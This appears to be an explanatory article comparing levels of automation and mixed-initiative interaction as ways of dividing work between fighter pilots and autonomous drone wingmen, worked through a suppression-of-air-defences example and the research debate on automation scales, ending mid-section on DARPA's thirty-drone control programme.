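# Levels of automation and mixed-initiative interaction in combat aircraft

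## What do a combat pilot and a machine have to divide between them?

Levels of automation and mixed initiative are two models for sharing work between a person and a machine. Levels of automation specify how much of each task the machine does, while under mixed initiative the person and machine decide this as they work. Both models originated outside the cockpit, but combat aircraft have become a hard case for them because air forces are about to give fighter pilots drones to command.

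These drones are uncrewed wingmen, combat aircraft that fly with a crewed fighter and take their tasks from its pilot. The US Air Force calls its versions Collaborative Combat Aircraft. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported a flight in which an F-22 pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback", giving an FQ-44 high-level directives and leaving the flying to its software.

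In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (2026), Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, who design cockpit displays at the German Aerospace Center, expect this to change the pilot's job fundamentally. Planning and managing the drones' tasks would become a main function of the pilot, and classic piloting would matter less, partly because cockpit automation is taking it over anyway. The drones carry sensors and weapons into the most dangerous airspace, while the crew manages them from a safer distance and goes in only if there is no other option. A briefing on the programme, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, describes the wingmen as "battle managed" in teams, not "flown", unlike older remotely piloted aircraft, which an operator controls directly.

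A pilot alone in the cockpit could not directly control several drone wingmen, because both hands are already on the stick and throttle of an aircraft that may be under fire. Matching several drones to several targets under time pressure is also a planning problem with many variables, and Ernst and colleagues note that human capability can limit how well it is solved. They cite a meta-analysis of 27 papers on interfaces for managing drone swarms, in which Hocraffer and Nam advised against manual operation, recommended at least partial automation, and warned against making the operator switch often between tasks.

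Even when the flying is automated, however, managing the drones takes mental effort. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) argues that wingmen add to the mental demands on aircrew. As sensors and software produce more options, the crew has to decide more often and gets no extra time for it. In the study, run at the French air force academy, 40 young military aircrew flew a low, terrain-following route for 15 minutes in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds they received a proposal, presented as coming from a drone, with a picture of a target and a reference point and a short statement of where one lay relative to the other. They had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

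Half the statements were false, and on the first flight the participants misjudged about half of them, which is no better than guessing. Eighteen of the aircrew then practised judging statements at a desk for 45 minutes. A day later, their error rate in the cockpit was 25%, compared with 43% for the 22 who had not practised. Unfamiliarity with the task therefore caused a good part of the errors, but since nobody did the first test without flying, the experiment cannot show how much flying contributed. It does show that checking a machine's proposal takes effort, even when the proposal is one sentence long.

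How many drone wingmen one pilot can handle is unsettled. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, mentions past suggestions of three to eight drones per fighter and reports a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the US Air Force, that too much data could overwhelm aircrews. The service was more optimistic almost two years earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reports that the Air Force's director of force design said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than planners had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy. That judgement came from tests and simulations, but the numbers are classified, so outsiders cannot check it. Breaking Defense (2026) still treats it as an open question whether a single pilot can meaningfully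 supervise several drones while flying a fast combat mission under fire.

### The terms

A pilot and an autonomous wingman form what researchers call a human–autonomy team, in which at least one person and at least one software agent work towards a shared goal and the agent has some freedom to decide. Agents vary in how much freedom they have. A drone that chooses its own route around a radar has enough to qualify, but an autopilot that only holds a heading hardly does.

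Situation awareness and workload are two measures of how the human is faring that come up throughout this subject. Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what will happen next. Workload is the mental demand of a task. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors after the task is over. The ratings show how demanding the task felt, not how well the person coped with it. When Hurault and colleagues used a shortened form of the questionnaire, rated workload fell by about the same amount in both groups, though the group that had practised improved far more at the judgement itself.

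Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* describes a trial in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58 drones against two opponents beyond visual range. The trial's main purpose was to find out how managing autonomous teammates as well as their own aircraft affects pilots' workload and situation awareness. The team made recommendations for the cockpit display, including how best to show the pilot the autonomous aircraft's planned actions.

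A human who delegates a task to a machine can give more or less detailed instructions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US military, distinguishes several levels of detail. At the most laborious level, the human programs the task's specifications and parameters. With less effort, the human can call a "play", a ready-made pattern of behaviour like a sports team's rehearsed move, and leave the machine to fill in some details. With still less effort, the human can name only a goal. Less detail generally means less work for the human, but also less knowledge of how the machine will carry out the task.

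Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when and against what a crew may use force. Better engineering cannot remove the limits they place on delegation. According to Breaking Defense, current Pentagon guidance lets wingman drones manage their own flight paths but requires a human pilot to authorise an attack. When a prototype wingman fired a missile at a digital target in a July 2026 test, the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans kept oversight of weapon release.

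### A mission against air defences

The example from here on is the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), a mission in which aircraft find the radars and missile launchers that protect an area and then jam or destroy them so that other aircraft can operate there. *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, adapts a scenario from the research organisation RAND in which an F-35 fighter both finds the missile sites and shoots at them. RAND's analysts expected planners to want to minimise the F-35's time in heavily defended airspace, so the paper adds uncrewed wingmen, which can go closer to the enemy than the crewed jet.

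A year later Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024), in *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, broke the mission into five tasks:

1. Supply sensor data. Somebody has to look for radars and launchers, and a wingman flying ahead may see them as well as the F-35 does, or better.
2. Update target data. The team keeps a current list of where the missile sites are. The F-35's systems check the quality of what the wingman sends, and the pilot stays in charge.
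3. Jam. This is electronic attack on the enemy's radars. The F-35 and the wingman have equal shares in it, with the wingman in the forward position.
4. Strike. The team attacks parts of the missile sites with weapons, and the pilot is in charge.
5. Assess damage. After the strike, somebody makes a first judgement of whether it worked.

The pilot keeps control of updating the target list and carrying out strikes because of the rules of engagement. An error in the list can make a missile hit the wrong target, so even this seemingly clerical task carries a responsibility that Stensrud and colleagues do not want to delegate to a drone. They suggest, though, that delivering a weapon may be technically easier for a drone wingman than the more advanced kinds of jamming. A sensible division of work therefore has to respect both what a machine can do and what a commander will let it do.

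Stensrud and colleagues worked out this case on paper, drawing on theory, their earlier work on wingmen and workshops with military officers. They call their conclusions preliminary. The case is used here so that both models can be applied to the same mission.

### Two models and three questions

A level of automation is a setting, chosen in advance, for how much of a task the machine does instead of the human, from fully manual to fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) developed the idea for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, using a ten-step scale, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. On the SEAD mission, a planner might set a high level for sensing and a low one for the strike, so that the pilot knows before takeoff which jobs the wingman will do.

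In mixed-initiative interaction, either the human or the machine may start an action or an exchange, such as a report, a question or a proposal, without being asked, and the two settle who does what during the task. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Guinn and Horvitz, 1999) describes this as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time. At one moment on the SEAD mission, the wingman may be better placed to jam while the F-35 strikes. At another, the wingman may be closer to the enemy and do the general sensing, while the F-35, which is better at combining data from many sensors, handles the targeting.

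Real systems seldom come with an honest label, so it helps to put three questions to them.

| Question | Levels of automation | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the division of work? | A designer, a planner, the pilot, or a rule in the software | Pilot and machine together |
| When do they set it? | Usually before the task, though the level may change during it | During the task |
| May the machine open an exchange unasked? | Only where the prescribed level provides for it | Yes |

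The National Academies say that the level of automation can change over time for any function, in reply to critics who object that the levels model treats a level as fixed once a system is built. They call automation adaptable when the human changes the level and adaptive when the machine does. A change of level in mid-flight therefore doesn't prove that a system is mixed-initiative, and neither does a machine acting without being told to.

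The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls of a fighter when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives. The system acts without being asked, but its designers decided beforehand when it would take over, and it neither proposes anything to the pilot nor waits for an answer. The National Academies class it as adaptive automation, and applying the three questions leads to the same classification.

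The cockpit display that Ernst and colleagues designed is harder to place. In their example, eight drones are on their way to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system pops up near the runway. The planning software recalculates, shows that the current plan is now likely to fail, and offers two alternatives. The pilot can compare them side by side, choose one or adapt it. Here the machine has opened an exchange unasked, and the two parties settle in flight which drone goes to which target. That looks like mixed initiative. Yet the split above it, in which software computes plans and the pilot sets goals and chooses, was the designers' decision, and nothing that happens over the airfield will change it. One system can give different answers depending on whether one asks about the drones' tasks or about the authority to assign them. (The display is so far a concept. Fighter pilots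 helped to develop it, and their evaluation of it is still to come.)

Jiang and Arkin (2015) surveyed mixed initiative between humans and robots and found no consensus on what the term means. Some mixed-initiative systems contain levels of their own. Stensrud and colleagues use a version with four, from a machine that may do nothing unasked except report to one that negotiates over everything. They also propose using mixed initiative alongside levels of automation that change during the mission. A wingman on the SEAD mission could then negotiate with the pilot over who jams which radar, while the level for the strike stays low and only the pilot authorises the shot.

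## How do levels of automation divide the work?

The ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea vehicles apply to a single decision, not to a whole vehicle or a whole dive. Their table has one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's. In simplified form:

| Level | What the human does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the options, selects an action and starts it | Carries out what the human has started |
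| 2 | Selects an action and starts it | Finds the options |
| 3 | Selects an action, perhaps not the suggested one, and starts it | Finds the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Accepts or rejects the computer's choice and starts the action | Finds the options and selects one |
| 5 | Approves the action before it starts | Selects an action and starts it on approval |
| 6 | Can stop the action before it starts | Selects an action, gives notice and starts it unless stopped |
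| 7 | Receives a report afterwards | Does the whole job and always reports |
| 8 | Can ask for a report | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Receives a report if the computer sends one | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Receives a report if the computer sends one | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The list that most people quote today has one line per level and describes only what the computer does, so readers have to infer the human's part. The longer 1978 table described the human's part too, including requests for options or for a report, so it showed whether the human or the computer had to communicate first.

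Suppose that on the SEAD mission the wingman has found three radars and somebody must decide which to jam first. At level 2, the wingman's software lists the three, and the pilot picks one and starts the jamming. At level 5, the software picks a radar and waits for approval. At level 6, it picks one, announces the choice and starts jamming after an interval unless the pilot stops it. If the pilot is too busy to answer, the software jams the radar at level 6 but not at level 5.

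In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Miller (2005) points out that the scale's levels describe the relationship of authority between human and machine but little of what either is doing. Level 7 could apply to pointing a camera or firing a missile.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens filled part of this gap in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation. The wingman might search for radar signals and identify the radars at a high level, without asking anybody, but make the decision at a middle level, where it only proposes a target. Once the pilot agrees, it could jam the radar itself at a high level again. A single level for the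 whole jamming task would not show that the pilot is involved at the decision stage.

The effect of automation depends on which stage a designer automates. The National Academies conclude from two decades of experiments that AI is most useful when it helps people understand events, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data. Automating a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, is most likely to leave the human unaware of what is happening.

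### A profile for the SEAD mission

Stensrud and colleagues borrow this way of profiling a system, but they assign the levels across the five tasks of the SEAD mission. They also add an entry for who is in charge of a task, meaning the human who has the discretion to carry it out. The table below follows their reasoning, with illustrative values on the 1978 scale.

| Task | Wingman's level | Reason | Must the pilot be in charge? |
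|---|---|---|---|
| Supply sensor data | 7 | The wingman may see as well as the F-35 or better, so it can search alone and report | No |
| Update target data | 4 | The F-35's systems have to check the quality of the data | Yes, because of the rules of engagement |
| Jam | 6 | The wingman has the same level as the F-35 and flies further forward | No |
| Strike | 5 | The wingman can deliver a weapon but waits for approval | Yes, because of the rules of engagement |
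| Assess damage | 3 | The wingman can suggest a verdict, and the pilot may disagree | Open |

If a rule requires the pilot to authorise every attack, the strike can be set no higher than level 5. At level 6, the wingman would fire even if the pilot was looking elsewhere. The limits on sensing and jamming are mostly technical, so those levels could rise as the drones improve.

Setting a profile before takeoff also requires the planner to predict what each party will be able to do. Stensrud and colleagues note that the pilot may delegate more or less than the plan allows once the wingman's real capability becomes clear. Planning is still useful because a wingman that already has its whole task needs little of the pilot's attention and can fly under radio silence, since it doesn't have to transmit to consult anyone.

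### Changing the level in flight

The pilot can also change a level after takeoff, which is called adaptable automation. For example, a pilot about to evade a missile might first let the wingman jam without approval. In adaptive automation, the machine changes the level. According to the National Academies, the trigger can be a set period of time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, physiological measurements, or a predictive model of the person.

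With adaptable automation, the pilot changes the level, and so expects the change and can prepare for it. Studies reviewed by the National Academies link this approach to greater trust, better situation awareness and readier acceptance. But pilots most need to hand over a task when they have the least time to do so, and Kaber and Riley reported in 1999 that operators can become too busy to change the level at all. Calhoun reviewed comparisons of the two approaches in 2021 and found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and preference, but warned that there were few studies. Those studies don't show what a fighter pilot would do with a missile inbound.

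The pilot can get around the timing problem by deciding in advance when the machine may change the level of automation. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes how the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project tried this. Researchers had earlier considered a "safety net" that would take control from a pilot who had lost consciousness or all sense of which way was up. Aircrew cautiously welcomed the idea, but the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The Cognitive Cockpit team looked for automation that could intervene without overriding the pilot.

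PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks) is a scale with six levels of automation. Before the flight, a "contract" between the pilot and the computer places each task at one of these levels. The term "contract" is borrowed from air-defence crews.

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What the pilot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Full authority |
| 1, At call | Give advice if the pilot asks | Full authority |
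| 2, Advisory | Give advice unasked | Accepting the advice |
| 3, In support | Give advice, and act if authorised | Accepting the advice and authorising the action |
| 4, Direct support | Act on its own advice unless the pilot revokes it | Revoking the action |
| 5, Automatic | Everything | Interrupting |

The middle levels are named after the army's terms for the support one unit gives another, so that military users would find them familiar. PACT has fewer levels than the 1978 scale, and its highest level gives the computer less autonomy. The pilot can still interrupt at that level, and no PACT level lets the computer decide whether to tell the human what it did.

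A task can get its level in four ways. It may start at the pilot's usual default, or the pilot may choose a level while planning the flight. During the flight, the pilot may change it by voice, touch screen or a switch on the throttle or stick. The software may also change it under rules the pilot has agreed to. Taylor and colleagues illustrate these rules with the release of chaff, the reflective material an aircraft throws out to confuse radar. The task is set to Automatic, but if less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to Direct support, Advisory or Commanded, though not to the two levels between these. The pilot can call up the conditions on a display.

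The rules rely on three pieces of software. One monitors the aircraft and its surroundings and recommends actions. Another uses brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls to estimate how well the pilot is coping. The third compares their outputs with the mission plan and changes the level of automation as the contracts allow. Taylor and colleagues consider a pilot who is diving towards the ground without noticing. They would move the ground-collision system from Advisory to In support, where it can act once the pilot approves. If the pilot had noticed but was struggling, the system would move up to Direct support and act unless the pilot stopped it. It would stay at that level even if the pilot could not recover, so that in principle the pilot could still revoke the action. An unconscious pilot could not do so, and the contract would then have the same result as the override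 that aircrew disliked, except that the pilot would have agreed to it before the flight.

The project demonstrated its system to the ministry in March 2001, using a scenario with a sudden threat and a change of route, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that the concept is feasible. They worked out the disorientation cases on a storyboard. Neither exercise shows whether pilots fly better with PACT than without it, or whether the software can assess a pilot's state reliably enough to be allowed to change the automation level.

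### Calling a play

PACT fixes how much authority the machine has over a task such as "release chaff", but someone still has to decide how large a task to hand over. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman addressed that question by proposing a playbook from which the human calls plays by name. Human and machine must use the same breakdown of tasks into smaller tasks, so that a named play means the same thing to both. They built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

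Miller's 2005 paper gives the example of a play called "Overfly target", which sends a drone with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to photograph it. The play is a sequence of smaller tasks, including takeoff, flying to the target and taking the pictures. Flying to the target is further divided into legs between waypoints. The operator can call the whole play and let the planning software choose the aircraft and route, or command each leg separately to control the route. The operator can also choose a level of control between these two and attach conditions to any part of the play.

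In Miller's analysis, automation can increase when the machine takes on a broader task, needs less approval, or controls more resources. These changes often occur together, but they don't have to. A drone allowed to plan an entire reconnaissance mission may still need approval for its plan before takeoff, and a drone that needs no approval may control only one sensor. A single number on a ten-step scale cannot distinguish the three kinds of change.

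For authority, Miller proposes seven relationships in place of the ten levels:

- Full: the machine decides and acts, and need not report.
- Inform: it decides and acts, and reports.
- Override: it goes ahead, but the human can step in.
- Approval: it submits a plan and waits.
- Recommend: it proposes a plan, and the human decides both what to do and who will do it.
- Monitor: the human plans and acts, while the machine watches and offers criticism.
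- None: the human delegates nothing.

Monitor has no counterpart in the 1978 table, where the machine's part starts with finding options. In Monitor, the human acts first and the machine comments, as a co-pilot might.

Each part of a play can have its own relationship. On the SEAD mission, a pilot might call a play for suppressing one missile site, with full authority for the flight to the site, override for the jamming and approval for the strike. A pilot in a hurry could give only the play's name, while one with more time could add that the wingman should approach behind a ridge and transmit nothing before a certain time. Miller concedes that the playbooks built by 2005 had largely ignored this second dimension, the choice of relationship. The software could make any plan that met the human's constraints, and it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

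The National Academies cite experiments in which playbooks reduced workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for, and users found them easy to understand. Later work extended playbooks to several people and several drones, but nobody had properly studied their effect on situation awareness. Calling a play puts a string of tasks in a queue, and the National Academies suspect that the human may then be slower to notice when one of them needs attention. As of 2022, nobody had combined playbooks with advanced AI such as deep learning either. Doing so would bring a new difficulty, because a play is useful only if the pilot can tell from its name roughly what will happen.

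### What naval experts preferred

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, asked naval experts to judge interfaces for commanding a group of uncrewed boats. The researchers started from an eight-level NASA scale and built one interface for each of two levels. At the lower level, "task delegation", the software proposes tasks and the human selects one. At the higher level, "goal delegation", the human sets goals, and the software works out the tasks and starts the best one. The human can intervene only after the task has started.

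Two experts tried both levels in a scenario that ran from low urgency to an acute threat. Each level had strengths in different situations, so the researchers built an interface that mixed the two and showed it to two more experts. The evaluations supported different levels of automation for the four steps of the military decision cycle (observe, orient, decide and act). In the resulting design, the software gathers and filters information by itself. It also makes a first interpretation, gives reasons for it and lets the human inspect the unfiltered data. It then ranks possible actions, and the human may overrule the ranking. The software carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but waits for the human before taking actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict.

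The pattern resembles both the four-stage model of 2000 and the SEAD profile. But it rests on four people's opinions of prototype interfaces, and the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions with the mixed version. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list a drawback, which is that operators can lose track of who is in control when levels differ from step to step and may change during a mission.

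In the study's "human-approved" setting, the software acts either after the human approves or after a visible countdown runs out. The first is level 5 on the 1978 scale and the second is level 6. The difference would matter in a fighter, because a countdown running out would not satisfy rules that require a pilot to authorise a strike.

### What critics object to, and how defenders reply

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, rejected the use of levels of autonomy. Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on such levels, and the co-chairs judged them "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counter-productive. They thought the studies focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also thought the studies wrongly implied that machines come in discrete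 grades of intelligence and that a type of vehicle can work at one level for an entire mission.

The complaint about whole missions is fair for many of the later scales, but less so for the original, which dealt with one decision at a time and had a column for the human. It doesn't apply to the SEAD profile or PACT, where the level varies by task and can change in flight. According to the National Academies, Kaber and Endsley, two researchers who defended the levels in 2018, make the same point in reply. The Defense Science Board recommended a framework that assigns cognitive functions to human or computer and lets the assignment vary with mission phase and level of command. This framework still divides the work, and a designer using it would have to decide how much of each function the machine may perform without human approval.

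The best argument for using levels comes from Kaber and Endsley, who hold that decisions about levels are central to putting any automation into use, whatever vocabulary the designer prefers. For example, someone has to decide whether the wingman may jam before the pilot agrees. Levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and a commander can write them into an order.

Their further claim, that levels allow designers to predict systematically how automation will affect awareness, workload and performance, has weaker support. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to Kaber in the same journal issue with *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They re-examined a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supporters of the levels often cite, and found that only four had used anyone other than students. They combined those four with their own experiment on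 licensed nuclear plant operators, and looked for a consistent relationship between the degree of automation and how people fared. Most of the correlations were zero, and the few others differed in direction. Five studies with varied methods don't prove that the level has no effect on experts at work, but the results do mean that a designer can't predict from a scale how a fighter pilot will perform.

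According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that the experimental results were inconsistent and called for more finely divided models, but defended the existing ones as useful and as the best available until someone produced a replacement. They reply that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, and that after 65 years the problem probably lies in the concept. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a middle position. Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, argues that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

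Several airlines that wrote a strict ladder of automation levels into their cockpit policies later dropped it, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Their pilots switched the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off independently, and the combinations didn't rank from low to high. The revised policies let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. A wingman with separate settings for sensing, jamming and striking would be just as hard to assign one overall level, which is a reason to prefer profiles.

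Profiles don't answer the objection by Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018). They argue that levels tell a designer what could be automated but not how the human and the machine will interact once it is. Their own method, coactive design, starts from what the two need from each other. If the strike is at level 5, for example, the wingman must wait for approval, but the level doesn't specify what the pilot has to see before giving it, how the wingman learns that the pilot has changed his mind, or what the wingman does if the radio link fails while it waits. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's own paper lists similar criticisms, including that levels don't address the right design question and don't identify who is responsible for the outcome.

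PACT partly answers Johnson and his co-authors, because its designers specified what information the pilot gets at each level, from advice before an action to a warning when one fails. They had to work this out separately because it doesn't follow from the ranking of the levels. Another question is whether a pilot with several wingmen should deal with each machine agent individually or with a single agent that represents them all. Jamieson and Skraaning faced the same question when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, and they found no useful guidance on it in the research on levels.

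## How does mixed initiative decide who acts next?

Under levels of automation, a planner can decide before takeoff whether the wingman may jam a radar without asking. Under mixed initiative, the pilot and the wingman make that decision during the flight, so both need a way to judge when to speak, act or leave the other alone.

Mixed initiative comes from research on conversation. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) traces the term to 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Most later work cites the 1999 article *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, which consists of an introduction by Marti Hearst and essays by Allen, Horvitz and Guinn. Hearst wrote the definition that many authors credit to Allen. Allen's essay classifies the ways a person and a computer can share the initiative, Horvitz's deals with the computer's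 uncertainty, and Guinn's covers how to evaluate such systems.

### Four degrees of initiative

Allen distinguishes four degrees of mixed initiative, and Stensrud and colleagues match each one with part of the SEAD mission.

| Degree | What a party may do unasked | Example on the SEAD mission |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited reporting | Pass on critical information as it arises | Sensing: pilot and wingman tell each other when the situation or the plan changes |
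| Opening a sub-dialogue | Start a short exchange to clarify or correct something | Targeting: the F-35 queries the status of a target, and the wingman answers |
| Initiative on fixed subtasks | Start on jobs that somebody defined in advance | Strike, and optionally jamming: the wingman requests authorisation, and the F-35 handles the clearance |
| Negotiated initiative | Bargain over who does what | Damage assessment: neither party has a fixed responsibility |

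With unsolicited reporting, the wingman may announce a new radar, but the software does not organise what follows. A wingman that can take part in sub-dialogues has to keep track of a question until somebody answers it. With initiative on fixed subtasks, the wingman can begin a job, but only one from a list. Negotiated initiative has no such list, and the roles are "opportunistically negotiated between them as the problem is being solved", as Allen puts it in a passage quoted by Jiang and Arkin.

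Stensrud and colleagues offer these matches as examples, and a designer could also let the wingman negotiate over jamming. But the matches are consistent with the limits on delegation. For the strike, the wingman is limited to fixed subtasks, because it may ask for authorisation but can't grant it to itself. Full negotiation is allowed for damage assessment, where the profile of levels left open who is in charge.

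An invented exchange shows how the degrees combine. While jamming site two, the wingman detects a fourth radar eight miles north of it and tells the pilot. The pilot asks how accurate the position is, and the wingman answers that it is accurate to 300 metres. The wingman then proposes to jam the new radar, since it is closer, while the F-35 takes over site two. The pilot replies that the F-35 is about to shoot at site one and can't do both, so the wingman should stay on site two for two more minutes. The wingman agrees and asks for authorisation to strike the new radar afterwards. The pilot refuses until the F-35 has checked the position.

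Nobody had decided in advance who would jam the fourth radar. The decision required both the radar's location, which the wingman had, and the F-35's next move, which the pilot knew.

Even free negotiation needs rules about turns. Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead (2004), in *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues*, argue that speakers can't take the lead whenever they like. Whoever opens a segment of a conversation controls it until it ends, and the other speaker has a different role. A wingman following this convention would finish answering the pilot's question about the position before bringing up the jamming.

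Allen also says that each party should weigh its own capability, the other demands on it, and its partners' capabilities before it takes the initiative. Stensrud and colleagues point out that this requires at least a basic understanding of each party's current situation in relation to the task. For example, a wingman that has information only about its own position can't determine whether the F-35 is better placed to jam.

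### Whether to wait, ask or act

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this judgement as a calculation. Horvitz was working at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that read a user's email for signs of a meeting. LookOut could wait, ask whether the user wanted help with scheduling, or fill in an appointment itself. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

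Take the choice between acting and waiting. Let p be the probability that the human wants the action. If the human does want it, acting is better than waiting by some gain b. If not, acting is worse than waiting by some cost c. Acting has the higher expected utility when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + b).

Horvitz writes the rule with four utilities, one each for acting and waiting when the action is wanted, and one each when it is unwanted. In this section, b and c are differences between pairs of these utilities.

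Suppose, using invented numbers, that jamming a radar has a benefit of 1 if the pilot wants it jammed and a harm of 3 if the pilot doesn't, because jamming gives away the wingman's position. The threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the wingman should jam only if it estimates a greater than 75% chance that the pilot wants this. If the pilot is busy evading a missile and can't spare the attention to correct a mistake, the harm of an unwanted action might rise to 9, which raises the threshold to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

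Danger can also lower the threshold. Horvitz notes that a user in a hurry may lose more when the computer fails to act. If the radar is guiding the missile, jamming it might be worth 9 to the busy pilot, which lowers the threshold to 0.5. A designer who teaches the wingman only to hold back when the pilot is busy therefore leaves out the cases where it should act more readily.

The wingman can also ask the pilot. Asking is usually worth less than the right action, because the answer takes time, but it does less harm than the wrong action. Suppose that asking gains 0.5 if the pilot wants the jamming and loses 0.5 if not, while acting gains 1 or loses 3, as before. For the busy pilot, both losses are three times as large. The rule then gives two thresholds for each pilot.

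| | Wait if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with time to spare | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| Busy pilot | Below 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.94 | Above 0.94 |

The confidence the wingman needs before it acts rises from 0.75 to 0.83 because it can now ask the pilot instead of only acting or doing nothing. The rule applies to each question separately, so a pilot could still receive too many in a row.

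Estimating p is the hard part. LookOut's developers trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and the classifier kept learning from what the user did. An air force would struggle to collect as many examples of what pilots wanted done about a radar that had just appeared, and the enemy would try to make the next case different from those examples.

Horvitz expected LookOut to guess wrong sometimes and tried to limit the disruption its mistakes caused. LookOut waited before offering help so the user could read the message, and it waited longer for longer messages. If the user ignored a question, it withdrew. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A wingman could similarly mark the area where a launcher probably is, rather than an exact spot. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds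 themselves, as a pilot might do when planning a mission.

The rule deals with what the pilot wants, not what the wingman is allowed to do. If a strike needs the pilot's authorisation, the wingman can only wait or ask, however high p is.

### Reactive and deliberative initiative

Jiang and Arkin classify mixed-initiative systems by which parts of a mission the human and the robot share (setting goals, planning and execution), when one takes the initiative from the other, and how they hand it over. Their main concern is robots for dangerous work such as disaster response.

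On timing, the main distinction is between reactive and deliberative initiative. In a reactive system, a stimulus directly triggers the machine's move. For example, the wingman might start jamming as soon as it detects a radar that guides missiles. It needs no model of the pilot or the mission, so it can respond very quickly. A deliberative system first infers the state of the operator, the task and the surroundings, then weighs the advantages and disadvantages of stepping in. Horvitz's rule is deliberative, as is a controller for tactical operations by Manikonda and colleagues, which Jiang and Arkin include in their survey. Under this controller, each robot predicts its human partner's intentions and changes its own goals to fit, though it may need the human's approval. Hybrid systems react to emergencies and deliberate about everything else, which seems the obvious choice for a wingman.

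Deliberation is only as good as the machine's estimate of the situation. Suppose that a radar on the SEAD mission goes silent. The enemy may have given up on it because of the jamming, may be moving it, or may have switched it off to hide it. Each explanation calls for a different next step. The wingman can't tell which is true, and it also has to guess how the pilot interprets the silence. Jiang and Arkin write that uncertainty about the human's goals, the state of the mission and the environment makes this kind of reasoning difficult. They also found that existing systems took too little account of the drawbacks and benefits of their own actions. A purely reactive wingman can also misjudge the situation, because the enemy could trigger its response with a decoy transmitter.

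The handover can fail too. Jiang and Arkin compare it with the handover of patients in hospitals, where errors have contributed to preventable deaths. One remedy is explicit coordination, in which the machine warns the human before it takes over. Bruemmer and colleagues suggested that a robot could announce that it was taking control and let the human veto this. In implicit coordination, each party anticipates the other's needs without a message. This works only if they share an accurate picture of the situation and of each other's jobs. A pilot and wingman under radio silence can only coordinate implicitly, so they would have to agree on most of the division of work beforehand, much as they would with levels of automation.

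### One operator and thirty drones

LookOut served one person with one calendar. The Mixed Initiative Control of Automata programme, run by the US military research agency DARPA, wanted one operator to control teams of up to thirty combat drones. Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues (2002) describe a design for it in *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System*. They expected dozens of values to change thousands of times during a typical mission, which is more than any operator could follow, so they asked what an operator needs to know to supervise the drones effectively.

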